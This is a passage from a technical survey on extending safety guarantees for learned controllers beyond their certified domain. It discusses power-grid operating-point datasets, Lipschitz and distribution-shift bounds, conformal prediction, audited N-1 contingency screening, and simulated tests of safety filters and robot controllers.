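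This finding is compatible with PGLearn's. If one shared factor scales all the loads and there is no local noise, the loads keep the same proportions, so every sample lies on a single line through the space of loads. PGLearn avoids this by adding noise to each load. Independent sampling also does much less harm on a grid with a few dozen loads, where the total load can still vary by 5% or more. The experiment would need repeating on a grid with hundreds of loads to show whether independent sampling still performs better there.

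Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, reached a nearly opposite result with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score. They trained networks to control voltage on a 59-bus grid and to dispatch 42 generators on a 372-bus grid. The training data were either 28,416 points from realistic time series, random points spread evenly over the range of those series, or random points clustered around the average. They tested all networks on the same 6,720 points held back from the time series and repeated each training run ten times.

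The time series gave clearly better results overall. Clustered sampling came close in how often its solutions broke a limit on the voltage task, at 1.57% compared with 1.19% for the time series. Networks trained on evenly spread points almost never found a valid solution to that task. Wolgast and Nieße found that a conventional solver also failed on more than 99% of those points.

The width of the sampling range probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues varied loads by 20% around a realistic average, whereas Wolgast and Nieße drew every quantity independently from its full range, which mostly produced impossible combinations. Their test also favored the time series, because the training and test points came from the same benchmark. They warn that networks trained on such limited data could fail in unusual conditions, which their test set was unlikely to contain.

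PFΔ varies the grid itself. It trained three kinds of network on a 118-bus grid and tested them on grids of 57 and 500 buses, where all three performed poorly. Cutting the number of training samples from 54,000 to 18,000 made little difference to most models, but including outages in the training data made a large difference. These results favor using a limited number of simulations to cover more topologies rather than more loads on the same topology.

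### Four ways to build a plausible set

Each common source of operating points leaves something out.

| Source | What it represents well | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Historical records | Combinations that really occurred, and how often | Rare emergencies and future changes in demand or equipment |
| Independent sampling | Variation of each load around a snapshot | Swings in total demand and regional patterns |
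| Sampling near the feasibility boundary | States in which limits bind | How likely each state is |
| Generative models | Patterns in the data used to train them | Conditions absent from those data |

Recorded operating points are the easiest to defend as plausible, but they include few abnormal situations, as Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) note in *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*. Long synthetic series can replace missing records, though their realism depends on the model that produced them. *A large synthetic dataset for machine learning applications in power transmission grids* provides 20 years of hourly production, consumption and line flows for continental Europe.

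Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis instead look for the boundary between secure and insecure points. Their inputs are mainly the power and voltage setpoints of generators. A 118-bus grid has 72 of them, too many to try every combination. Their method starts from an infeasible point and finds the nearest point that satisfies an easier, relaxed version of the grid's equations. A hyperplane through that nearest point cuts off a region that cannot contain a secure point. After many such cuts, between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴⁰ of the original input box remained, depending on the grid, and this remainder contained every secure point. They then sampled the remainder and the area around the boundary to get a balanced mix of secure and insecure points.

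A mix of operating points that includes boundary cases is useful for teaching a classifier where the boundary lies, but it is a poor basis for a probabilistic guarantee. The failure rate measured on it depends on how many boundary cases the researchers chose to include.

Generative models could in principle let operators share the patterns in their records without sharing the records themselves. In *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets*, Hoseinpour and Dvorkin (2025) use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. At each step, they adjust the sample to better satisfy the power flow equations. On test grids of 5, 24 and 118 buses, this correction made the synthetic data match both the original data and the power flow equations more closely.

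But they had no real records to learn from, so their "ground truth" came from varying each load independently between 80% and 100% of its nominal value and solving the OPF problem. The experiment therefore shows that the model can reproduce a distribution, in this case one that makes total demand nearly constant on a large grid. An operator would have to repeat the experiment with real records to learn whether the model captures how customers behave.

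### Measuring the quality of a dataset

Baù and colleagues propose three measures for comparing datasets. The first shows how evenly each quantity, such as a generator's output, spreads over its allowed range. They divide the range into B bins, with 100 as an example, and let p_k be the share of samples in bin k. The score is the normalized entropy

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_B log p_B)/log B,

averaged over all quantities of the same kind. It is 0 if every sample falls in one bin and 1 if the samples are spread evenly.

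The second measure compares which limits bind in different samples. It classes each quantity as at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, and the score is the average share of quantities whose class differs between two samples. The third measures how often each limit binds. It caps this frequency at one half, so a limit that always binds adds no more to the score than one that binds half the time, and it leaves out limits that never bind in any of the datasets being compared.

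Baù and colleagues also propose a new way to generate data, which draws a total demand uniformly from a wide range and then draws random loads that add up to it. If the grid cannot serve those loads, the solver adjusts them as little as possible to make them feasible. The table compares this method with independent sampling on the 1,354-bus grid, using 10,000 samples for each.

| Measure | Independent, ±20% | Independent, ±100% | Total demand chosen first |
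|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of generator output | 2.3% | 9.3% | 14.9% |
| Difference in binding generator limits | 2.6% | 19.2% | 44.8% |
| Difference in binding line limits | 0.09% | 1.43% | 2.87% |

Choosing the total first helps most with generators. A fourth method, RAMBO, searches for solutions as far as possible from those already found. It scored best overall on the second and third measures, but its main calculation took 30 to 115 times as long. Baù and colleagues could run it only on grids of up to 118 buses.

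Line limits rarely bind in any of these datasets, and hardly ever on the 57-bus grid. Baù and colleagues therefore warn that a network that stays within the limits in testing may not have learned to do so. This probably helps explain why the formal proofs showed no line violations for some networks on that grid. The proofs are still valid, but they provide little evidence of how the same methods would perform on a congested grid.

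All three measures give higher scores for variety among solvable cases, so a dataset could score well with combinations of loads that no customer would produce. Baù and colleagues chose not to train networks on the data, so they do not show that a better score leads to a safer controller.

Engineers who want to define a certified domain need a different number, the share of real operating points that fall inside it. This would be the counterpart of the recall that Katz and colleagues measured for runway images. A grid operator could calculate it hour by hour from its own records and publish the percentage without releasing the data. The operator would have to include hours with outages and hours in which the solver failed, because those are the most likely to lie outside the domain and omitting them would inflate the percentage.

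## What mathematics says about a guarantee outside its domain

A worst-case proof over X implies nothing about operating points outside X, and some points will fall outside however carefully engineers draw the domain. The town's two networks satisfied the same proof but behaved differently at 105 MW. Safety filters have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues state that a filtered system stays safe if it starts inside the filter's invariant set. If a fault pushes the state just outside that set, the theorem no longer applies, even if the filter would bring the system back.

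To extend a guarantee past X, engineers need an extra assumption that links the inputs outside X to those inside it.

### Limiting how fast a violation can grow

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. Suppose a proof limits the violation to v everywhere in X, and the violation is Lipschitz with constant L. At an input whose nearest certified point is a distance d away,

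violation ≤ v + Ld.

For example, let v be 0.02 pu for loads up to 100% of their maximum, and let L be 0.5. If one load reaches 110%, d is 0.1 and the violation is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07 pu. The guarantee weakens gradually outside the domain, but much faster when many inputs leave it together. If 99 loads all reach 110%, the straight-line distance is 0.1 × √99, or about 1, and the same L gives a bound of 0.52 pu.

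The Lipschitz constant L has to hold outside X as well as inside it. For the town's network that levels off, imports stay at 48 MW for any demand between 60 and 100 MW, so an engineer who measured L on that range would get zero and conclude that imports never change. Above 100 MW, they rise by one megawatt for each megawatt of demand. With the correct L of 1, the bound at a demand of 105 MW is 53 MW, which equals the actual imports. The network's own output is flat above 100 MW, so a small Lipschitz constant for the network does not keep imports from rising. L has to describe the violation, which also depends on demand.

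Some physical systems have no finite L. For example, when a source held at 1.0 pu supplies a constant-power load through a resistance, the voltage at the load is (1 + √(1 − p))/2, where p is the load as a fraction of the maximum the circuit can deliver. The first 1% of load lowers the voltage by 0.0025 pu, but the last 1% lowers it by 0.05 pu. The slope grows without limit as p approaches 1, and for p > 1 the equation has no real solution.

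*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses a Lipschitz bound to decide where a robot can trust a learned model of its motion. The model's error at a new point is at most its error at a training point plus L times the distance between them, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. The trusted domain contains every point within a chosen distance of selected training points. In a one-dimensional illustration, the largest training error was 0.116, no point in the domain was more than 0.363 from the data, and L was 0.192, so the error was at most 0.186 throughout the domain. The paper notes that L can be larger outside the trusted domain, and its planner keeps the robot inside.

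They also had to estimate L from samples. The user chooses the probability that the estimate exceeds the true constant, but strictly, that probability holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity. The method needs three such constants, so they calculate that 95% confidence in each gives 86% confidence in the whole guarantee.

### Why computed constants are loose

Engineers can compute an upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant L from its weights instead of estimating L by sampling. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general.

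The simplest valid bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes this bound as loose for networks trained without limits on their weights. The town's network with two canceling units shows why. Its imports are 48 − z₁ + z₂, and z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so its true constant is 0. But each of its two layers has a constant of √2, so the bound is 2.

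A tighter method, LipSDP, uses the bounds on a ReLU's slope, which always lies between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how LipSDP turns finding a bound into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. For the town's network, it gives a constant of 1. At 10 MW beyond the certified range, the product therefore bounds imports at 68 MW and LipSDP bounds them at 58 MW, while the true figure is still 48 MW. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP scales very poorly to the deep and wide networks used in practice.

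Both bounds hold for every input, because they depend only on the weights. An engineer can get a smaller constant by considering only the units that can switch inside X, but that constant may be wrong outside X, where other units can switch.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a bound of this kind fails if the relation between inputs and correct outcomes changes. If one of the town's circuits trips at a demand of 80 MW, the other is overloaded, but the input is still inside X, so d is zero and the formula adds nothing to v. Whatever the value of L, the formula cannot account for a variable that d leaves out, which here is the state of the circuits.

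### Errors that feed back

A bound that is useful for a single decision may be worthless for a long sequence of them, because in closed loop an error at one step changes the input at the next. If each step can multiply a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 0.05 can grow by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, to 0.34 after 20 steps. If the controller also adds a new error of 0.01 at every step, these errors alone can add up to 0.57. With a factor of 0.9, their total would never exceed 0.1.

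A stable system does not guarantee a factor below 1 once a learned controller is in the loop. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out both with an expert in control and with no control at all. In these systems, any smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from recordings of the expert can still make errors in operation that grow exponentially larger than its errors on the expert's data as the number of steps increases.

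The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The expert for each system would destabilize the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert, so a learner that imitates well must destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned controller tested.

The result has exceptions. Ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and controllers that commit to several actions at a time did much better in the simulations. But if the system is unstable without control, the exponential growth can occur whatever learning method engineers use, unless they can collect data beyond the expert's recordings.

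### Measuring how much probability has moved

Probabilistic guarantees need a different kind of extension, because their domain includes a distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which a controller fails form such a set, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance.

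Suppose a controller fails on 1% of inputs from the old distribution. In deployment, 95% of inputs still come from that distribution and 5% are of a kind never seen in it. The total variation distance between the old and deployment distributions is 5%, so the bound on the failure rate is 1% + 5% = 6%. If the controller fails on every input of the new kind, the actual failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, so the bound is almost exact.

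The bound needs no Lipschitz constant and no assumption about how the controller behaves on the new inputs, but it becomes useless under a large shift. For example, the town's controller fails only on the one day in 200 when demand exceeds 100 MW. If a heat wave makes every day like that, the distance is 99.5% and the bound on the failure rate is 100%, which any controller satisfies.

Total variation can also be large when inputs barely move. If 673 equal loads each vary independently by up to 20%, the standard deviation of total demand is only 0.45%. Operators would regard a 1.35% rise in average demand as trivial, but the old and new distributions of the total would hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of about 0.87. For a controller that had a 1% failure rate before the rise, the bound guarantees only that the new rate is at most 88%.

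Engineers also have to know the distance between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the densities of both. Counting the recorded hours outside the old range gives only a lower bound on the distance, because the inputs inside the range may have shifted too.

The distances add up over many steps. If the distribution of the next state differs from the assumed one by at most η at each step, the chance of a failure over T steps rises by at most Tη. A mismatch of 0.1% per step therefore adds up to 2 percentage points over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a finite-horizon guarantee from such a one-step mismatch. It bounds the mismatch by how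 accurately a low-level controller follows the learned controller's commands, and engineers can improve that accuracy by design.

### Calibrating a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. For example, if a network predicts the flow on a line, engineers might use the method when they want an interval that contains the true flow 90% of the time.

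1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside n other operating points for calibration.
2. At each calibration point, record a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and true flow.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Add and subtract this margin from every new prediction.

With 99 calibration points, the margin is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof, which works for any model and any data distribution.

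The calibration data define the method's input domain, even though nobody writes it down. A 105 MW afternoon is not exchangeable with a set of days below 100 MW. The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that with a large calibration set, the coverage of the interval they actually get falls below its target about half the time. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration points, they should aim for about 94%.

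When exchangeability fails, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances, so engineers can reduce the loss by giving little weight to data that no longer resemble present conditions. The bound can still be too loose to use. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the loss it allows tends to 2, or 200%, which provides no information. In the same example, a bound based on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions still allows an interval with 90% coverage.

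### Reweighting the old data

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a shift instead of only limiting the damage. It gives each calibration point x a weight

w(x) = new density at x / old density at x,

so inputs that have become more common count for more. The new point gets a weight by the same formula, and the method treats its score as infinite when choosing the margin. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the target coverage then holds under the new distribution, provided that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

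"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test points. When the researchers resampled the test data to create a shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

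The guarantee also requires the old distribution to give some probability to every region where the new one does. If the old data stop at 100 MW and demand reaches 105 MW, the system has left its domain. The old density there is zero, so the ratio of new to old density is undefined. No calibration points lie there either, so we cannot estimate the size of the errors by reweighting the data. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for changes in how often old conditions occur, but it cannot extend the guarantee to conditions absent from the old data.

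Near that limit the method becomes uninformative. Suppose 99 calibration points have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 21. The new input then has 21/120, or 17.5%, of the total weight, which exceeds the 10% allowed for misses, so the interval must be infinitely wide. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 999 calibration points have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 200, the 1,000 points are equivalent to about 35 equally weighted points by a standard formula.

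Pournaderi shows that calibration data can lose less of its value than the largest ratio suggests. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data but 1% of the new population, which gives a ratio of about 21. An earlier method would keep only about 5% of the calibration data. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average ratio over the most affected 5% of the new population, which is 5.2, so much less of the data's value is lost. But a guarantee that allows 5% of predictions to miss could hold even if every prediction for the subgroup missed. If the subgroup were the hours after a line outage, operators would care most about those misses.

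In practice engineers have to estimate the ratio, and they then lose the exact guarantee. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) caps the weights and excludes new inputs that have too little support in the calibration data. In tests on molecules, it cut the coverage error by more than half compared with existing methods. But the guarantee then applies only to the inputs it keeps, so engineers again have a domain and still need a plan for everything outside it.

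The ratio is especially hard to know when the controller causes the shift, because its decisions determine the new distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) rejects weighted conformal prediction for this reason.

### A correct rate over the long run

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each outcome. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the rate the method aims for at step t, the rule is

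αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval, and a success narrows it slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval includes every possible value, so the next prediction cannot miss. This keeps αₜ within fixed limits, and so the total of all the adjustments stays bounded too. The average miss rate after T steps therefore has to be close to α, whatever the data do.

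With a target of 10% and the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the average miss rate over T predictions is within 181/T of the target. This bound allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and about 2 after a year of hourly predictions.

Correct average coverage does not guarantee coverage in any given hour. Suppose a sudden shift makes every finite interval miss, and nobody updates the calibration scores. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. It eventually settles into a cycle of nine infinite intervals followed by one miss. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but none of its intervals is useful to an operator.

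Gibbs and Candès had much better results on stock-market volatility. The method kept coverage close to 90% through periods when a fixed method failed badly, including the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. They measured coverage over windows of about two years, which is reasonable for a series of forecasts, but a grid operator cannot make up for a blackout with good predictions afterward.

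Forcing average coverage to stay closer to its target can make individual predictions worse. A perfect method with a 10% chance of missing at every step would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the count within 5 of the target, a method has to widen or narrow its intervals to correct the count, even when nothing has changed. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that if the permitted error in average coverage shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the requirement on any data and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction when the data are stable. They also prove that a tighter requirement necessarily makes coverage at individual moments less accurate. The fixed-step rule enforces an error of order 1/T, so its intervals keep fluctuating.

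### Limiting how far inputs move

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far inputs move, unlike total variation. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When average demand rises by 1.35%, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0135, although the total variation distance is 0.87. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within that distance of the old one. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, every distribution in the ball satisfies

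new average loss ≤ old average loss + Lρ.

This bound averages the Lipschitz extension over inputs. It covers distributions with inputs outside the old domain, where density ratios fail, but it limits only the average violation. A radius of 0.005 allows loads to be 10 percentage points higher on 5% of days, or 100 points higher on 0.5% of days. With L = 0.5, the average violation rises by at most 0.0025 pu in both cases, but the violation on the higher-load days could rise by 0.05 pu in the first case and 0.5 pu in the second.

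Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, combine this bound with a limit on the error from having little training data. PAC-Bayes theory applies to a controller drawn at random from a distribution that training adjusts. With high probability over the training sample,

average cost in deployment ≤ average cost in training + Lρ + C,

where L is averaged over the controllers. The term C shrinks as the sample grows and increases with how far training moves the distribution of controllers from one fixed in advance. Their method assumes known linear dynamics, a finite number of steps, and training disturbances that are independent samples and rarely extreme. Under these assumptions they can calculate L directly from the matrix that maps disturbances to costs, which is far easier than bounding it for a large neural network. Training can then also favor controllers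 that are less sensitive to a shift.

In their example, a controller acts on a two-variable system for ten steps, and the radius ρ is 0.08. This permits a shift of about 0.017 in the mean of every disturbance, slightly less than one standard deviation. The ordinary bound failed at every training sample size they tried, while the robust bound held. But they chose the test shift to stay inside the radius, where the theorem already guarantees the result. The test shows that ignoring the shift matters, but gives no reason to believe that 0.08 would cover the shift in a real deployment. The robust bound also concerns average cost, so it does not cap the chance of breaking a safety limit.

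In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's path among moving obstacles and try to reduce the radius of distribution shift that their guarantee must cover. They object that adaptive conformal methods guarantee safety only on average over time. Their system measures a condition such as traffic density, generates synthetic calibration data for that condition, and adds a margin for distributions within a radius r of the synthetic one. If the measured condition captures what has changed, r has to cover only the generator's error.

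L1 adaptive control goes further and tries to enforce the radius. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) adds a controller that counteracts the difference between a system and its model, including random disturbances with no fixed maximum. This guarantees that the true distribution of states stays within a Wasserstein ball around the model's predicted distribution at all times. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines this controller with one learned from an expert, using a separate training method to limit the shift caused by imperfect imitation.

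The setup divides the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part. The known model must start in a known bounded set, while the true system may start from a different distribution. The guarantee needs no samples from the true system. A large enough unknown force could push the system out of any ball, so a radius calculated without such samples has to come from limits that the engineer assumes on the unknown part. The engineer therefore still sets the radius indirectly, by choosing those limits.

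### What engineers still have to choose

All these extensions replace the choice of a domain with another choice. A Lipschitz bound needs a constant that holds where nobody has tested the system, weighted conformal prediction needs a density ratio, and the total variation and Wasserstein bounds need a distance or radius. Adaptive conformal inference needs only a step size, but it provides no guarantee about a particular moment.

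The new choice can be harder to check than the old one. An operator can tell from a single reading whether demand is above 100 MW. The operator needs many readings from after a shift to tell whether the distribution of demand has moved by more than ρ, and a heat wave may end before they arrive. Records of how far the distribution moved between past summers are a sensible starting point for choosing ρ, but the next shift may be larger.

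## Simulated tests of certificates under changing conditions

In a simulation, researchers can create a shift of known size, leave an old certificate in place and count how often the system fails. This lets them test the assumptions behind a guarantee without risk, at least for the changes they think of. In one such experiment, on the N-1 security of power grids, the certificate failed badly on two of the three grids tested.

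### A threshold set on past operating points

To confirm that a grid is N-1 secure, an operator has to run a full AC power flow for every outage on the contingency list. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, a July 2026 study by Jayakumar Manoharan of the Electric Power Research Institute, tests ways to skip some of these runs. For each outage, a fast linear estimate moves the lost line's flow onto the remaining lines in fixed proportions and uses the worst estimated overload as the outage's score. Outages with low scores skip the full check.

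Safety depends on where engineers set the threshold for a low score. Manoharan chose the highest threshold at which at most 15% of the skipped outages overloaded a line at past operating points. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and its domain is the distribution of those operating points. It holds for new operating points only if outages with a given score are still about as likely to cause an overload.

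Manoharan then scaled up the load on three test grids to represent a controller that pushes the grid into more stressed states. The violation rate among skipped outages stayed within the 15% budget on the 300-bus grid but reached 50% to 86% on the 118-bus and 1,354-bus grids.

### Why no threshold worked

In the stressed 1,354-bus grid, the linear estimate predicted no overload for 97% of the outages, but all of those outages caused one. Changing the threshold for which outages to check cannot fix this. Suppose the estimate puts the worst line at 70%, 80% and 95% of its limit after three different outages, but the true figures are 104%, 108% and 115%. A threshold of 90% skips the first two outages and a threshold of 75% skips only the first, but every skipped outage causes an overload. The only safe threshold is below every estimate, which means checking every outage.

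Online adjustment failed for the same reason. Manoharan used adaptive conformal inference to move the threshold after each outcome, but the violation rate on this grid could not fall below roughly 50%. A safety margin did not help either. Skipping every outage with no predicted overload gave a violation rate of 33.5%, and skipping only those with at least 10% predicted spare capacity gave 33.6%. This means that few of the misjudged outages can have had scores close to the limit.

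The linear estimate leaves out changes in voltage and reactive power, which matter more as a grid becomes stressed. In addition, an outage counts as a violation if it overloads any monitored line, so one line near its limit can turn many outages into violations at once. Both factors probably contributed to the sudden failure, although the study does not separate their effects.

The 300-bus grid was under much less stress. Only 4% of its outages caused an overload, compared with 34% on the 1,354-bus grid and 63% on the 118-bus grid. Its good result is therefore weak evidence that the estimate works better there.

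### Auditing the present operating point

Manoharan's repair keeps the linear estimate but stops relying on it for safety. At each new operating point, the method works as follows:

1. Score every outage on the list with the linear estimate.
2. Pick a random sample of the outages, regardless of their scores, and run a full power flow for each. This is the audit.
3. Start with a low threshold. Among the audited outages below it, count how many caused an overload, and use a binomial confidence limit to bound the violation rate for all outages below the threshold.
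4. If the limit is at most 15%, move to the next higher threshold. Stop at the first one that fails and keep the last one that passed.
5. Run a full power flow for every outage above that threshold and skip the unaudited ones below it.

At 90% confidence, a threshold with 40 audited outages below it passes if at most two of them caused an overload. Even with no overloads, a threshold needs at least 15 audited outages, because 0.85¹⁵ is the first power of 0.85 below 10%. The experiments needed at least 27, because the method also had to allow for choosing among eight audit sizes. As written, the rule starts from the lowest score, where there may be too few audited outages for any threshold to pass. Engineers would then have to start at the first threshold with enough audited outages.

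The audit samples the same outages that the certificate covers, so the guarantee does not depend on past data or on how the controller chose the operating point. If the linear estimate is poor, thresholds fail and more outages get a full check, which takes more computing time but does not reduce safety.

The method stayed within its budget on all three grids:

| Grid | Violation rate among unchecked outages | Share of full studies still needed |
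|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

Manoharan reports savings of 29% to 75%. The study gives two figures for the largest grid, and only one of them, 47%, falls within that range. In a separate test on batches of about 1,000 outages, the violation rate exceeded 15% in 5.8% of batches on the 118-bus grid and in none on the other two grids. The guarantee allows the rate to exceed 15% in up to 10% of cases.

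A stricter budget reduces the savings. With a 5% budget, the 118-bus grid needs every full study, and with a 1% budget, the 300-bus grid does too.

### What a 15% budget allows

This certificate is much weaker than N-1 security, which allows no violations. If 200 outages fall below the threshold, 30 of them could overload a line. If the audit has already checked 40 and found no overloads, all 30 could be among the remaining 160, a rate of almost 19%. Manoharan therefore offers the method as a screening aid, not as a replacement for full checks where the rules require them. He also suggests always checking a small set of high-impact outages.

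The certificate covers only thermal limits, so a skipped outage could still cause a voltage problem or make generators lose synchronism. It also excludes outages that split the grid, which are about 5% of the total on the 300-bus grid.

The method also assumes that the power flow model is correct. If the model contains a wrong line rating or treats an open line as in service, the audit checks a different grid from the real one. The experiments could not reveal such an error because the same model produced both the audit results and the outcomes used to judge them.

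Only one test actually changed the controller, and the new controller was an optimizer, not a trained network. It minimized cost on a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus grid and ignored possible outages. At the same loads, 61% of outages caused an overload under the optimizer, compared with 30% under the previous dispatch rule. The old threshold then had a violation rate of 16.6%, only slightly above the allowed rate. The audit reduced this to 4.3% but avoided only 16% of the full studies. The evidence that a change of controller can invalidate an old threshold is therefore much weaker than the evidence that heavy load can.

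### A safety filter that shifts its own inputs

Sometimes a step meant to make a system safer causes the shift. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car that has to overtake one vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. A simple controller drives the car until a learned filter predicts danger and switches to a learned backup controller. They used conformal prediction to estimate how much each of five filters overestimated safety, and made each filter switch earlier to compensate.

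Earlier switching put the backup controller in charge while the car was still far from the other vehicles, a situation the controller had rarely seen in training. With the largest correction to the filter, the car crashed or left the road in 22% of 50 trials, compared with 2% with the smallest correction and 46% without a filter. Even the worst filter therefore made the car safer, but the conformal guarantee no longer applied because the calibration data came from the old switching rule.

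Tabbara and colleagues respond much as Manoharan does. They fix the final switching rule, run it from new starting states drawn from the deployment distribution, and count the failures. If k of N runs fail, they model the probability of a safe run with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. A combination of all five filters failed in 2 of 50 runs, which supports a failure rate of at most about 12% with 95% confidence, and more runs would narrow the estimate.

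The deployment distribution in this experiment was a set of ranges for starting positions and speeds in the simulator. Fresh runs therefore corrected for the new switching rule but not for any difference between the simulator and a real road.

### Testing a new controller on the old one's records

Fresh runs on a real system would mean letting an unproven controller act. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) avoid this by training a replacement controller in simulation. They then estimate how it would perform on the real system from that system's records of the old controller, which is already known to be safe.

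Suppose the old controller chooses a recorded action 20% of the time in a given state, and the new one would choose it 30% of the time. That step gets a weight of 1.5, which is 30% divided by 20%. Engineers multiply the weights along each recorded run and use the weighted average of the safety costs to estimate the new controller's average cost. They deploy the new controller only if an upper confidence bound on that average is below the limit. The bound remains valid however often they check it as data arrive.

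A poor simulator may increase the real data needed, but it does not weaken the guarantee. The method also keeps the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller within a fixed budget. In its simplest form, the first test gets half of the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the total never exceeds the budget however many tests follow.

The weights can grow quickly. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 117. The proof requires a known upper limit on the weights, so in practice the new controller has to stay close to the old one. The old controller must also sometimes take the actions the new one would take, which rules out records from a fixed rule such as the town's, where each demand always produces the same setting. The result applies only to the environment that produced the records, so a later change requires new data.

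New data can also show that very little can still be certified. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests rules that accept some of a model's predictions and withhold the rest. After a 5% change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, new labels restored the accuracy of accepted predictions to 91.3%, but the rule accepted only about half as many. After a 10% change, it accepted none. Likewise, when Manoharan's method can certify nothing, it checks every outage, but a grid operator can fall back on a power flow solver, while many other systems have no such backup.

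### Stability without better performance

A controller can remain stable when conditions change and still perform worse than the simpler controller it was supposed to improve. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) simulates a two-joint robot arm carrying different payloads. A neural network adds corrections to a standard adaptive controller, and a filter adjusts those corrections to keep a learned Lyapunov function decreasing.

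An early version was trained on payloads up to 0.8 kg and tested on payloads up to 2 kg. Between 1 and 2 kg, the arm stayed under control, but its tracking error was 26% to 31% larger than with the standard controller. The error was already 32.5% larger at 0.8 kg, so performance began to degrade inside the training range.

A later version trained on payloads up to 1.5 kg did best near 0.4 kg. In a separate test at that payload, it cut the tracking error by 41% with normal friction and by 24% with five times as much friction. With payloads from 0.8 to 1.5 kg, its error was 23% to 39% larger than the standard controller's.

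The worst failure occurred with no payload and normal friction, which was also within the training range. The tracking error was 22 radians, about three and a half full turns, compared with 0.5 radians for the standard controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to the filter, which divides by a measure of how strongly the motors can affect the Lyapunov function. When that measure is close to zero, a tiny numerical error becomes a large torque. Their proof describes an idealized filter without this effect, so the domain was not the problem here.

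The proof for an imperfect model of the arm does not cover the best-performing version, which had the 41% improvement, because that version also omitted a safety margin the proof requires. With a margin, the error was 6% to 13% larger than the standard controller's.

### Fewer collisions despite a wrong probability

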